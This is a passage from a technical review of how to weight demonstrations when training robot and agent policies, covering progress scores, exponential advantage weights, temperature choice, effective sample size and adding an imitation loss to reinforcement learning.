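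5. Multiply each chunk's cloning loss by its weight, add up the results and divide by the sum of the weights.

In the file example, suppose μ and σ are both 0.25 and κ is 0.5. The stage-based scores then give weights of 0.55 for listing the files, 0 for the wrong move, 0.45 for the restore and 1 for the final move, so the policy learns to recover from the mistake without learning to make it.

These weights partly measure speed, because every chunk contains the same number of actions. Chen and colleagues set κ to 0.01, which corresponds to folding a shirt in about 90 seconds, the pace of the fastest 5% of demonstrations. A careful demonstrator who makes the same movements more slowly gets lower weights.

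They tested the method on 200 hours of T-shirt folding, using a robot model that had already learned other tasks. The table gives successes in 12 trials after 40,000 training steps.

| Training | Starting from a flat shirt | Starting from a crumpled shirt |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform cloning on all the data | 1 | 0 |
| Uniform cloning on demonstrations under two minutes | 7 | 0 |
| Weighted cloning with an earlier progress model | 6 | 3 |
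| Weighted cloning with the stage-based model | 10 | 8 |

Keeping only fast demonstrations helped with folding but not with flattening a crumpled shirt. The large gain over uniform cloning is unlikely to be due to chance. The comparison between the two progress models is weaker evidence, since two equally good policies would show a gap at least as large as 8 to 3 about one time in ten.

Progress scores can also help when every recording succeeds. *Grana* (2026) applied a similar weighting rule to the assembly of model aeroplanes and cars, adding 12 successful robot runs to the original 20 demonstrations. Weighted cloning raised the success rate from 50% with uniform cloning to 75% on the aeroplane, and from 42% to 67% on the car. Each gain is only three trials out of 12, but it fits the explanation that progress can rank chunks even when all the runs have the same final outcome.

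Other researchers have tried to make the labels easier to produce. *ARM* (2026) has annotators mark segments only as moving forward, backward or standing still. Its weighted policy folded towels with 99.4% success. *Graph-Reweighted Behavior Cloning with Human Interventions for Precise Robotic Manipulation* (2026) uses no learned progress model and instead estimates progress from a graph of which states can reach which others.

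### Scoring mistakes and recoveries

A progress model can be accurate over a whole task and still miss small mistakes. Qin and colleagues tested one such model, Robometer. On clean recordings, its predictions rose almost perfectly in order, with a rank correlation of 0.994. But it rated the moments before a mistake above the moment when correction began in only 9% of cases, compared with 74% for their own model.

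Annotators marked the moment each correction started, and the researchers used these times as training labels. Marking took about 43 seconds per recording, and three annotators typically placed the mark within 0.2 seconds of one another. They agreed less on when the mistake began or the recovery ended, so the researchers did not use those times as labels.

Away from a retry, the model learns to predict the fraction of the recording that has elapsed. Near a retry, it learns from pairs of moments ranked by value. Moments up to about 2.4 seconds before or after the mark should have a higher value than the mark. The loss for a pair is −log σ((V₊ − V₋)/0.1), where σ is the logistic function, V₊ is the value that should be higher and V₋ is the other value. The loss is 0.31 if V₊ is 0.1 above V₋, and 1.31 if it is 0.1 below. Pairs further from the mark count less.

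The researchers then took the change in value over chunks of 16 actions and applied nearly the same weighting rule as Chen and colleagues, with a different threshold for each task. They compared this method with uniform cloning and with weights from a critic trained to predict the steps left until success. Each success rate comes from 20 trials.

| Task | Uniform cloning | Progress critic | Retry-supervised values |
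|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a spoon | 60% | 65% | 85% |
| Stack three blocks | 45% | 80% | 95% |
| Fold a towel | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Put an object in a drawer | 10% | 40% | 60% |
| Average | 41% | 63% | 80% |

The weights may explain this. The progress critic gave actions that annotators had marked as bad an average weight of 0.54, while the retry-supervised model gave them 0.11. For recovery chunks, the averages were 0.44 and 0.64 respectively. The retry-supervised model therefore lowered the weight of bad actions without lowering the weight of everything near them. It still gave no weight to about 15% of chunks from successful demonstrations, roughly the same share as the progress critic.

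The method assumes that corrections work. The annotators did not mark failed corrections, collisions or long detours, and the researchers note that exploratory retries may not follow the same pattern of falling and rising value. The experiments used only cloning, so they show that the scores improve what a policy learns from demonstrations, but not whether the recoveries would persist through later reinforcement learning.

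### Choosing the length of a segment

A long segment can hide a mistake because a difference score depends only on the segment's two ends. If the wrong move and the restore formed one segment, stage-based progress would be 0.3 at both ends, so the score would be 0 and both actions would get the same weight. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (Zhou, Dong and Kao, 2026) describes a related problem for robots that learn to reach goals. An agent that corrects a mistake can arrive at the same later state as an agent that made no mistake, so the later state reveals little about the earlier action.

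Scoring a short segment can miss the value of an action that helps only later. Moving a chair out of the way may show no progress until the robot reaches the table behind it. A good critic could credit the move immediately, but Zhou and colleagues point out that when the reward comes only at the goal, the advantage of a single action shrinks exponentially with distance from the goal. With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, wasting one step lowers the discounted return by 0.009 if the goal is 10 steps away and by 0.0013 if it is 200 steps away. A critic with errors of 0.01 could not reliably detect either difference.

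Chunks of 16 or 25 actions match the number of actions these robot policies output at once, which makes the weights easy to apply but the scores sensitive to noise. The stage-based model's mean squared error on new demonstrations was 0.009, or a typical error of about 0.09, while a fast chunk gains only 0.01. The differences are probably still useful because the model makes similar errors on neighbouring frames, and these cancel in the subtraction.

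A developer can also cut demonstrations between subtasks. This gives each segment a clear purpose, but a script written for a fixed order of subtasks can misplace the cuts when someone repeats a step. Before choosing a segment length, the developer can score a few known mistakes, recoveries and preparatory steps at several lengths and check which length separates them.

### Luck in returns and state values

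Scoring by realised return favours risky actions, even when they are worse on average. *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting* (Hong, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a choice between a certain reward of 0.6 and a coin flip that gives 0 or 1, which averages 0.5. If a developer trains a policy to copy only recordings with returns above 0.8, only winning flips remain in the data. The policy learns to flip every time and gets 0.5 on average, although every recording it copied got 1.

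Softer weights reduce this bias but don't remove it. If weights rise exponentially with return, at the temperature of 0.1 that the researchers used in some experiments, the flip still gets, on average, about 27 times as much weight as the sure reward.

Scoring an action by the change in state value credits it for whatever happened next. Suppose the demonstrators chose equally often between a sure reward of 0.6 and a coin flip that pays 1 or 0. The value before the choice is 0.55, so a winning flip scores +0.45, a losing flip −0.55 and the sure reward +0.05. The flip averages −0.05, so the raw scores rank the options correctly. But if the developer sets negative scores to zero, the flip's average rises to 0.225, more than four times the sure reward's score. Progress scores can have the same fault. If a risky grip slips half the time, giving the slips zero weight leaves only the successful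 grips for the policy to copy.

The remedy is to average over outcomes before computing the weight. A critic for Q(s,a) would learn 0.5 for the flip and 0.6 for the sure reward, which gives advantages of −0.05 and +0.05. The average is harder to estimate for rare behaviours. If an action that succeeds half the time appears in only three recordings, there is a one in eight chance that all three succeed, and the critic may then estimate that the action always succeeds.

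Hong, Agrawal and colleagues also tested their weights in three simulated control tasks in which random actions replaced 10% of the agent's choices. The weights still beat uniform sampling, but this noise affected every choice alike, so the test would probably not reveal a preference for gambles.

### When good demonstrations are a small minority

Many datasets contain a few excellent recordings among many poor ones. This is a particular problem in offline reinforcement learning, which learns from stored data without collecting more. Its algorithms usually penalise the policy for departing from the data, so if 95% of the data is poor, the penalty mostly keeps the policy close to poor behaviour. In 2023 two papers proposed changing the weights on the data so that the penalty keeps the policy close to the few good recordings instead.

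Hong, Agrawal and colleagues gave every step of a recording the same weight, which rose with that recording's return. A second version subtracted the expected return from the recording's starting state, so that an easy start would not count as skill. They mixed recordings of expert and random behaviour in simulated walking and hopping tasks and scaled the results so that random behaviour scored 0 and the expert 1. These are the results for cloning:

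| Task and share of expert recordings | Uniform sampling | Best 10% by return only | Weighted, adjusted for starting state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 1% | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Hopper, 5% | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Half-cheetah, 5% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Half-cheetah, 10% | 0.02 | 0.77 | 0.68 |

Weighting could recover nearly expert behaviour from 5% of the recordings, though not in every task. Having only 1% was usually too little. On 30 ordinary datasets, which contain more good recordings, offline algorithms did about as well with the weights as without them.

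Adjusting for the starting state worked less well when the starting states varied widely. A poor driver who starts near the destination can earn a high return, and Hong, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Uniform Sampling*, found that subtracting an estimated return only partly corrected for this. They instead trained a network to give each state-action pair its own weight. Their aim was to make the weighted data resemble recordings from a better policy:

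maximise J(π) − α · E_D[w(s,a) · C(s,a)].

Here J(π) is the policy's estimated return, C is the penalty for departing from the data and α is its strength. The network learns weights that raise the average reward of the weighted data. A second condition keeps the weights consistent along a path, so that the steps leading to a high-weight state also have high weights. A KL penalty stops the network from putting nearly all the weight on a few rare pairs. The method is called density-ratio weighting because w is a pair's frequency in the imagined better data divided by its frequency in the real data.

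The researchers tested density-ratio weighting on 72 imbalanced datasets. When recordings had similar starting states, it beat uniform sampling but not whole-recording weights. When starting states varied, it beat both. It also works on fragments of recordings, for which a total return may not exist. In the experiments, weakening the penalty everywhere often worked less well than reweighting it, which gives developers who anchor to mixed demonstrations a reason to check the weights before lowering the anchor strength.

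Later, *OASIS* (2024) based whole-recording weights on both reward and safety costs, and *HarnessMDP* applied them to language-model agents. The 2023 results come from simulated robots that learned only from stored data, so they do not show how the weights behave when a policy also learns from new experience.

### Rare behaviours with low scores

Hong's methods protect a rare behaviour only if it earns a high return. Progress scores can reduce the weight of asking before a deletion, as a critic trained on finished jobs does. Asking changes no files, so its progress score is 0 and, with the earlier values of μ and σ, its weight is 0.25. A deletion that adds 0.3 to progress has a weight of 0.55. If demonstrators ask 10% of the time, a policy trained on the imitation term alone would ask only about 5% of the time.

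Scores based on what most demonstrators do are riskier still, because they assume that most demonstrations are good. Sojib, Ghattas and colleagues (2026), in *Good in Bad (GiB)*, divide recordings into subtasks and discard those that differ most from the same subtask in typical recordings, which keeps the good parts of flawed recordings. On a real task of putting a toy vegetable in a drawer, the policy succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 15% when it trained on all the data and 45% when the researchers discarded whole recordings that contained errors.

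A rare but useful action can therefore look like an error. In one coffee-making recording, deviation was highest when the robot nudged a coffee pod upright, an action that few demonstrations contained. The researchers also tested a task with two valid methods, picking up a pot by its left or right handle. The part of their system that judges whole recordings accepted both methods and rejected the faulty recordings. But each valid method appeared in a third of the data, so the test does not show what would happen to a method that appeared in only 2%.

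Uniform weights do not guarantee protection either. *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) shows that plain cloning can concentrate on the most common parts of a task and fail to learn rarer ones. A developer can check for both problems by labelling a few examples of each behaviour that must survive, then comparing each behaviour's share of the demonstrations with its share of the total weight. If asking makes up 10% of the data but only 5% of the weight, the score has halved that behaviour's influence before reinforcement learning begins.

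## Turning advantages into imitation weights

The robot studies above turned progress scores into weights with hand-made rules, such as clipping each score to between 0 and 1. The standard rule for advantages multiplies the cloning loss of each demonstrated action by exp(A/β), where A is the action's advantage and the temperature β sets how sharply the weights rise with advantage. When a developer scores whole segments, A is the segment's advantage, so every action in the segment gets the same weight.

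### Deriving the exponential weight

Peng and colleagues derive this rule by finding the best policy that stays close to the data and then fitting a network to that policy. Let μ(a|s) be the policy that produced the data, here the demonstrators' policy. For a single state, the derivation is as follows.

1. Choose π to maximise the expected advantage, Σ π(a|s)·A(s,a), while keeping KL(π‖μ) below a limit ε. Without the limit, π would put all its probability on the action with the highest estimated advantage.
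2. Replace the limit with a price β per unit of divergence, and add a term with multiplier α that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The quantity to maximise is now Σ π·A − β·(Σ π·log(π/μ) − ε) − α·(Σ π − 1).
3. Set the derivative with respect to π(a|s) to zero, which gives A − β·log(π/μ) − β − α = 0.
4. Solve for π. The result is π*(a|s) = μ(a|s)·exp(A(s,a)/β) / Z(s), where Z(s) = Σ μ·exp(A/β) makes the probabilities sum to 1.
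5. Fit the network's policy π to π* by minimising KL(π*‖π). The only part that depends on the network is −Σ π*·log π, which equals an average over the data's own actions: −(1/Z(s))·E_μ[exp(A/β)·log π(a|s)].
6. Drop Z(s) and average over all the demonstrations. The loss is then E_D[exp(A/β)·(−log π(a|s))], the data anchor with w = exp(A/β).

The method needs no formula for μ, because the demonstrations are samples from it. A tight limit ε corresponds to a large β, and as β grows the loss approaches plain cloning. As β approaches zero, only the best demonstrated action in each state influences the loss.

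The weights can only rescale the probabilities of actions that appear in the data. Suppose an action with an advantage of 1 makes up 1% of the data in some state, and the other actions have advantages close to 0. The target policy π* gives that action a probability of 2.7% at β = 1 and about 36% at β = 0.25. An action that no demonstrator took keeps a probability of zero. If the reward undervalues a demonstrated action, its probability shrinks but never reaches exactly zero.

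### Where the derivation is approximate

The true gain from a new policy depends on the states the new policy visits, but the derivation averages over the states in the data. Peng and colleagues note that this is a good estimate only while the new policy is similar to the one that produced the data. They also apply the KL limit on average over states, so the new policy may move far from the data in a few states. They set β by hand instead of solving for the value that matches a chosen ε.

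Dropping Z(s) gives states with a large Z(s) more influence on the network. This wouldn't change the best policy if the network could set its probabilities in each state separately, but a real network shares parameters between states. Z(s) is large where some actions are much better than others. If two equally common actions have advantages of +1 and −1, Z(s) is 1.5 at β = 1 and 27 at β = 0.25, whereas it is 1 in a state where all actions are equally good. A small β therefore trains the network mostly on states where the choice of action matters to the reward.

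The derivation also assumes exact advantages and a network that can represent π*. Each assumption can fail badly enough to need its own remedy. The joint loss also contains a reinforcement term, so even with exact advantages the trained policy would differ from π*.

### Three early methods

Wang, Xiong and colleagues introduced MARWIL, a method for learning from recordings of unknown players, in *Exponentially Weighted Imitation Learning for Batched Historical Data* (2018). They write the weight as exp(βA), so their β is the inverse of the temperature here. They prove that, with exact advantages, the target policy is at least as good as the recorded one in every state. In a car-racing simulator, they recorded ten runs with a good hand-written driving rule and ten with random steering. Plain cloning scored 2,710, and the score rose with each increase in β, reaching 9,492 at the largest value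 they tried. The experiment therefore does not show when weights become too sharp.

Advantage-weighted regression followed in 2019. Within one state, using the advantage instead of the return does not change the relative weights of actions, because subtracting V(s) multiplies every weight by the same factor. The subtraction does change the relative weights of different states, because the loss leaves out Z(s). If returns are about 10 from an easy start and 1 from a hard one, return-based weights at β = 1 are about 8,100 times larger for the easy start. When Peng and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to do a spinning kick, advantage-weighted regression scored 0.77 on a scale where 1 is the highest possible return, and reward-weighted regression scored 0.05. Part of the gap arose because advantage-weighted regression also reused older data, but removing the subtraction alone clearly hurt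 performance in a separate test.

Both methods estimate advantages from the returns that followed each action, so they share the bias towards lucky gambles described earlier. Wang, Novikov and colleagues (2020), in *Critic Regularized Regression*, show that this bias can persist at every temperature. Their method instead uses a critic to calculate the advantage as Q(s,a) for the recorded action minus the average Q of a few actions sampled from the current policy. This compares each recorded action with the current policy's actions, so once the policy outperforms the demonstrators, most demonstrated actions have negative advantages, even those that were good by the demonstrators' standard. On a task where a simulated humanoid runs down a corridor, learning only from stored data, exponential weights scored 918 and plain cloning scored 220. AWAC, also from 2020, uses the same exponential weight.

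### Temperature and effective sample size

If three demonstrated actions have advantages of +1, 0 and −1, their weights are 2.72, 1 and 0.37 at β = 1, and 54.6, 1 and 0.02 at β = 0.25. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise average. For these three actions, it is 3 if the weights are equal and approaches 1 as one weight becomes much larger than the others.

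| Weighting rule | Share of the +1 action | Share of the 0 action | Share of the −1 action | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 33% | 33% | 33% | 3.00 |
| Exponential, β = 4 | 42% | 33% | 25% | 2.88 |
| Exponential, β = 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 1.96 |
| Exponential, β = 0.25 | 98% | 2% | 0.03% | 1.04 |
| Exponential, β = 0.25, clipped at 20 | 95% | 5% | 0.1% | 1.10 |
| Positive advantages only | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |

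At β = 0.25, the developer is in effect training on one of the three collected examples. This makes the gradient noisier, and the network can overfit to the few examples with large weights.

### Filters, clipping and normalised weights

A binary filter gives weight 1 to actions with positive advantages and 0 to the rest. It needs no temperature, no single example can dominate, and the critic's advantage estimates only need the correct sign. But it gives an excellent action and a barely adequate one the same weight, and it can discard most of the data. When Wang, Novikov and colleagues trained a humanoid to run, their filter kept 10–12% of the actions. It scored 412, compared with 586 for exponential weights and 382 for plain cloning. On an easy task, swinging up a pole on a cart, the filter scored 860 and exponential weights scored 664. Wang and colleagues suggest that a small set of good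 actions is enough for a simple task, while exponential weights let the policy copy too many poor actions.

Filters can also be too strict early in training, before the critic is reliable. *A Closer Look at Advantage-Filtered Behavioral Cloning in High-Noise Datasets* (2021) describes a filter that uses a statistical test and starts out lenient. With this filter, the share of accepted actions changed more smoothly, but final performance only matched the ordinary filter's. For a developer who wants to preserve behaviour, the main problem with filters is that they don't protect actions given zero weight.

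The clipped exponential, w = min(M, exp(A/β)), gives every action a positive weight of at most M. Peng and colleagues added the limit because occasional huge weights can make the gradients explode. Wang, Novikov and colleagues set M to 20. At β = 0.25, every action with an advantage above 0.75 gets that same weight. Clipping also limits how much the weighting can raise the probability of a rare good action. In the earlier example of an action in 1% of the data, a cap of 20 reduces its target probability from about 36% to about 17%.

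*Potential-Guided Flow Matching for Vision-Language-Action Policy Improvement* (2026) uses clipped exponential weights to train a robot model. The same network also learns to estimate how promising a situation is, and that part of the loss weights all examples equally. If failed attempts had little weight there too, the network might never learn to rate them as failures.

Normalising divides each weight by the average weight in its batch. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) normalises exponential weights this way for numerical stability. Normalising also keeps the average weight the same when β changes, so the anchor strength λ keeps its meaning. In the three-action example, the average weight before normalising is 1.4 at β = 1 and 18.5 at β = 0.25. Without normalisation, lowering β would make the anchor almost 14 times stronger at the same λ. The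 drawback is that each weight then depends on the rest of the batch. In a batch of three actions with advantages of −1, each would get a weight of 1, just as it would if all three advantages were +1. Large, mixed batches make this less likely.

These rules can also be combined. A reasonable default for an anchor is an exponential weight with a moderate temperature, a cap that few examples reach, and normalisation over large batches. Filters suit data with many poor actions and few behaviours worth keeping.

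### Choosing the temperature

The weight depends only on A/β, so the effect of a given temperature β varies with the scale of the advantages. If a developer multiplies all rewards by 10, they must also multiply β by 10 to keep the same weights. Wang, Xiong and colleagues divided advantages by a running average of their size so that the same β would have a similar effect across tasks.

Once the advantages are divided by their standard deviation, a developer can estimate the effective sample size in advance. If the advantages follow a bell curve, it is about exp(−1/β²) of the data, which is 78% at β = 2, 37% at β = 1 and 2% at β = 0.5. Temperatures between 1 and 2 are therefore a sensible place to start. Real advantages often include more extreme values than a bell curve, which lowers the effective sample size further.

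Training can be sensitive to the temperature. In developing *LAPO* (2022), a method for learning from mixed recordings, Chen, Ghadirzadeh and colleagues found that a high temperature kept the policy too close to the recorded behaviour, while a low one produced very large weights that disrupted training. Each task needed its own setting, so they replaced the exponential with two fixed weights, 0.9 for actions with positive advantages and 0.1 for actions with negative ones.

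*LAPO* then varied this split on 12 simulated tasks, with random behaviour scoring 0 and an expert scoring 100. Averaging its results gives 64 for equal weights, 86 for a split of 0.7 and 0.3, 91 for 0.9 and 0.1, and 85 for 0.99 and 0.01. Most of the gain came from favouring good actions by little more than two to one. With three training runs per task, the differences among the three unequal splits are too small to rank them. This suggests starting with mildly unequal weights, which also let behaviour that the critic may have misjudged keep more influence.

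A low effective sample size is an early sign that the weights are too sharp. *Positive-Only Drifting Policy Optimization* (2026) measured effective sample size in a simulated dance-tracking task, using a different training rule that also has a temperature. At the lowest temperature, the effective sample size was 11% of the number of samples, and training was slow. At a temperature 100 times higher, the method used more of the samples but no longer captured small differences in reward. Combining several temperatures worked better than either one alone.

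A program can also adjust the temperature β during training. Gao, Orfanoudakis and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Matching Policy Optimization with Mirror Descent and Entropy Constraints*, sample several actions from the policy in each state and weight them by exp(A/β). The program lowers β when the effective sample size is above a target and raises it when the size is below. This failed when they removed a separate term that kept the policy's actions varied. The policy collapsed to nearly one action per state, so all the samples had similar advantages and the weights became nearly equal. This put the effective sample size above the target, so the program lowered β towards zero, which did not restore the variety.

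Effective sample size computed on demonstrations can also stay high when a rare behaviour has lost all its weight. If 90 of 100 examples have a weight of 1 and the ten that show the rare behaviour have a weight of 0, the effective sample size is 90. A developer should therefore keep checking each behaviour's share of the total weight, along with the effective sample size and the share of weights at the cap. If many weights reach the cap, raising β is better than relying on clipping, because clipping removes the ranking among the best actions.

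### How critic errors grow

An error e in the estimated advantage multiplies the weight by exp(e/β). An error of 0.5 multiplies it by 1.6 at β = 1 and by 7.4 at β = 0.25. Lowering the temperature β magnifies the critic's errors along with the real differences between actions.

Estimation errors affect rare actions most, because their values are the hardest to estimate. Suppose the critic's estimate for a rare action is equally likely to be 0.5 too high or 0.5 too low. At β = 0.25, the action gets either 7.4 times its proper weight or about a seventh of it. Averaged over many training runs, it gets more weight than it should, but in about half of them the anchor has little effect on it.

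Critics also make systematic errors. Wang, Novikov and colleagues found that their critic increasingly overrated poor recorded actions relative to the policy's own actions during training. The policy therefore tended to copy more poor actions as it improved. To make the comparison stricter, they subtracted the highest Q among the sampled actions instead of the average. On the humanoid running task, this kept only 2–5% of the data and lowered the score to 226, well below plain cloning.

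A common remedy is to train two critics and use the lower estimate. In *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, leaving out the second critic reduced the performance of critic-regularised regression by about 21%. But taking the lower estimate reduces values most where the critics disagree, which is often where data are scarce. A higher temperature is the safer way to allow for an unreliable critic when the imitation term serves as an anchor, because it moves all the weights towards plain cloning.

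Weighted cloning cannot choose an action that is missing from the data, even with an accurate critic. In *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Mao, Qu and colleagues (2025) argue that methods limited to recorded actions become too cautious when nearly optimal actions are rare. Their alternative searches for better actions near the recorded ones, then fits the policy to what it finds. The search radius is ε·exp(−αA), where ε and α are constants, so it is larger around poor actions than around good ones. This helps a policy improve on its data, but it is less suitable for preserving a behaviour that the critic undervalues, because the search replaces the demonstrated action with one the critic rates higher.

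### When two good actions conflict

Weighted cloning can fail even with perfect advantages if the policy's action distribution has only one peak. Suppose a robot must steer around an obstacle straight ahead. Steering values near −1 take it left, values near +1 take it right, and anything between −0.5 and +0.5 hits the obstacle. Many robot policies output a bell curve over steering values. If half the demonstrations go left and half go right, all weighted equally, the best-fitting curve has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. About 38% of its samples hit the obstacle, and the most likely action is to drive straight into it.

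If the two routes are equally good, no temperature can fix this, because their weights stay equal. If one route is better, a low temperature helps, but only by removing the other route from the training signal.

The fitted curve fails differently when one alternative is rare. If 90% of the demonstrations go left and 10% go right, the curve has a mean of −0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.6. Only 1.5% of its samples go right, and about 29% hit the obstacle because the few demonstrations that go right make the curve fit the common route less well.

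The averaging happens because the last step of the derivation fits the policy by forward KL, which penalises it for missing either route. Chen, Ghadirzadeh and colleagues point out that reverse KL would make the policy settle on one route instead. But that would discard the other route, and reverse KL requires the probabilities of the data-generating policy, which developers usually do not know and can only estimate with error. Averaging is mainly a problem for continuous actions such as steering. A language model gives each possible next token its own probability, so it can keep two different continuations without averaging them.

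To measure the effect, Chen, Ghadirzadeh and colleagues used a similar obstacle task in which going left gave a reward of 1, going right gave 10, and hitting the obstacle gave 0. Most of the recorded actions went left. A bell curve fitted with exponential weights averaged 2.43 because many of its actions hit the obstacle. A mixture of several bell curves avoided the obstacle and averaged 4.39, but it still often went left.

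### Policies that can keep several peaks

LAPO addresses the conflict with a latent variable z, a hidden input that selects among ways of acting. A decoder network turns the state and z into an action, so one range of z can produce left turns and another right turns. The decoder trains on the demonstrations with advantage weights, and a second policy learns which z to choose to maximise value. LAPO keeps z between −2 and 2 because values outside that range can produce actions unlike any in the data. When a decoder was trained on data with two separate peaks, only 19 of its 5,000 samples fell between them.

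Weighting made the decoder produce the rare route far more often. In the obstacle task, 9% of recorded actions led to the high reward. According to *LAPO*, a similar decoder trained with uniform weights produced such actions only 4% of the time, while the weighted decoder did so 45% of the time. Adding the policy over z raised the average reward from 4.24 to 10.00, the maximum, which means the agent always went right. Maximising value over z can therefore eliminate a less rewarded behaviour that the decoder still represents. On 12 simulated tasks with mixed data, LAPO scored 49% higher on average than the next best method.

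Diffusion and flow policies represent several peaks by turning random noise into an action over a series of steps. In flow matching, training draws a noise sample x₀, takes a demonstrated action x₁, and picks a point between them, x_t = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁, with t between 0 and 1. The network v learns to predict the direction from noise to action, using the loss

w(s,a) · ‖v(x_t, t, s) − (x₁ − x₀)‖².

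To act, the policy starts from new noise and follows the predicted directions in small steps. Different noise samples can lead to different peaks. Weighting this loss avoids computing log π(a|s), which takes a lot of computation for such policies. Gao and colleagues prove that, with weights of exp(A/β)/Z(s) and a sufficiently flexible network, the trained policy equals the π* from the derivation, with their current policy in place of μ.

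They tested their method on a simulated robot arm that gets a reward only when it completes a kitchen task. It completed 40% of the seven tasks on average, compared with 23% for the next best method, though results varied widely between the five training runs. The weighted loss was not the only cause, since completion fell to 14% when the researchers stopped the agent from choosing the best of eight sampled actions during training. In a simpler test with four equally good goals, the flow policy headed for whichever goal was nearest. A diffusion policy trained by another method favoured some goals over others, even though it could represent all four. A flexible policy can keep several behaviours, but whether it does depends on the training method. The agents in both tests learned from their own experience, so neither test measures how well weighted flow policies preserve demonstrations.

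Zhou and Levine (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance*, compared ways of using the same critic to improve flow policies on 26 simulated manipulation tasks with stored data. Exponentially weighted cloning and filtered cloning both did worse than strong actor-critic methods, which train the policy directly to choose actions that the critic rates highly. Their method outperformed them all. It aims at the same target as exponentially weighted cloning, μ·exp(A/β), but doesn't weight the loss.

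It trains a plain clone on all the data, and a second network that adjusts the clone's predicted directions according to a requested advantage y. The second network also trains on extra actions sampled from the clone, because the data usually contain only one action per state and the requested advantage otherwise tended not to affect the output. When the policy acts, it runs the second network with a high value y₊ and a low value y₋, multiplies the difference between the two outputs by a guidance strength g, and adds the result to the clone's prediction. The researchers add noise of variance σ² to the advantage labels during training. In theory, the guided policy has a temperature of β = σ²/(g·(y₊ − y₋)). With σ² = 1, y₊ = 1 and y₋ = −1, a strength of 0.5 gives β = 1 and a strength of 2 gives β = 0.25.

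A developer can therefore change the temperature after training. The clone trains with uniform weights, so a sharp temperature does not reduce its effective sample size or erase what it has learned. This makes the approach attractive for preserving behaviour, although strong guidance can still stop the agent from using a behaviour that the clone retains. Very strong guidance usually lowered performance, and the researchers have not yet tested the method in a policy that keeps learning from new experience.

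## Adding the imitation loss to the update and changing it over training

Once each demonstrated action has a weight, the developer can add the imitation loss to the reinforcement-learning update. They then have to choose λ, which balances the two losses, and decide whether to change it during training. The schedule matters a lot for rare behaviours, because several well-known methods lower λ to zero long before training ends.

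### One update, step by step

Training with a data anchor repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy and store its states, actions and rewards.
2. Estimate the advantages of those actions and compute L_RL from them.
3. Draw a separate batch of demonstrated actions.
4. Estimate the advantage of each demonstrated action with the current critic, or look up its stored segment score, and convert it into a weight.
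5. Treat the weights as constants, compute the weighted cloning loss, and add λ times that loss to L_RL.
6. Update the policy with the gradient of the sum, and update the critic with its own loss.

The two batches stay separate because L_RL assumes that the policy itself produced the actions. The imitation loss for one demonstrated action is exp(A/β) · (−log π(a|s)). The weight exp(A/β) must be treated as a constant because training could otherwise reduce the loss by lowering A instead of making the action more likely. If the policy and critic share a network, gradients through A would train the critic to underrate demonstrated actions. This error would be worst for behaviours that the policy has almost dropped. With A = 0 and β = 1, the slope of the loss with respect to A is 0.1 when the action has probability 0.9 and 4.6 when it has probability 0.01.

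Recomputing the weights at every update keeps them consistent with the current critic and lets demonstrated actions lose weight as the policy improves. Using stored segment scores avoids this recomputation, but any scoring error then persists throughout training.

### Why the same λ can mean different things

The balance between the losses depends on the ratio of λ times the length of the cloning gradient to the length of the reinforcement gradient. For example, if λ is 0.5, the cloning gradient has length 1 and the reinforcement gradient has length 2, the ratio is 0.25. The table shows how ordinary changes to the code or the reward alter this ratio.

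| Change | New ratio | λ that restores 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Multiply all rewards by 10 | 0.025 | 5 |
| Sum the cloning loss over 128 demonstrated steps instead of averaging it | 32 | 0.0039 |
| Divide both losses by the size of a combined batch of 1,024 policy steps and 128 demonstrated steps | 0.031 | 4 |

This makes published coefficients hard to compare. In *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to stack blocks. They multiplied the reinforcement gradient by 0.001 and the cloning gradient, summed over 128 demonstrated steps, by 1/128. The second factor turns the sum into an average, so λ is effectively 1,000.

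That number can't be judged by its size alone, because the two losses have different units. The arm received −1 for every step it spent away from the goal, with γ = 0.98, so returns could be as low as −50. The cloning loss was a squared error between actions. For a Gaussian policy with a standard deviation of 0.1, −log π changes 50 times as fast as the squared error, so a weight of 1,000 on the squared error is equivalent to a weight of 20 on −log π.

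Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a common algorithm that limits how far each round of updates can change an action's probability. Many implementations divide the advantages by their standard deviation, so λ does not depend on the reward's scale. The balance between the reinforcement and imitation gradients can still drift. When nearly every run succeeds, the advantages become small and the division enlarges them again, so the reinforcement gradient stays large although there is little left to learn. A developer can track the balance by recording the lengths of both gradients during training.

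### Methods that combine the two losses

Demonstration-augmented policy gradient (DAPG) adds a fading cloning term to an ordinary policy gradient. Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, used it to train a simulated hand with 24 moving joints to relocate a ball, turn a pen, open a door and hammer a nail. They cloned 25 demonstrations of each task, then continued with reinforcement learning. *Dexterous Imitation Made Easy* (2022) writes the gradient as

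g = Σ_rollouts A(s,a) · ∇log π(a|s) + Σ_demonstrations w(s,a) · ∇log π(a|s),

where w shrinks exponentially to zero during training. If each update multiplied w by 0.95, for example, it would fall to 60% of its starting value after 10 updates and 0.6% after 100.

The demonstrations cut training to the equivalent of a few hours of robot time. The resulting policies also moved more like people and coped better with variations in the task. *Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) adds that the policies outperformed the demonstrations while keeping some of their style. This is encouraging, but not a hard test of preservation, because the human-like movements worked well and the reward may have done little to discourage them.

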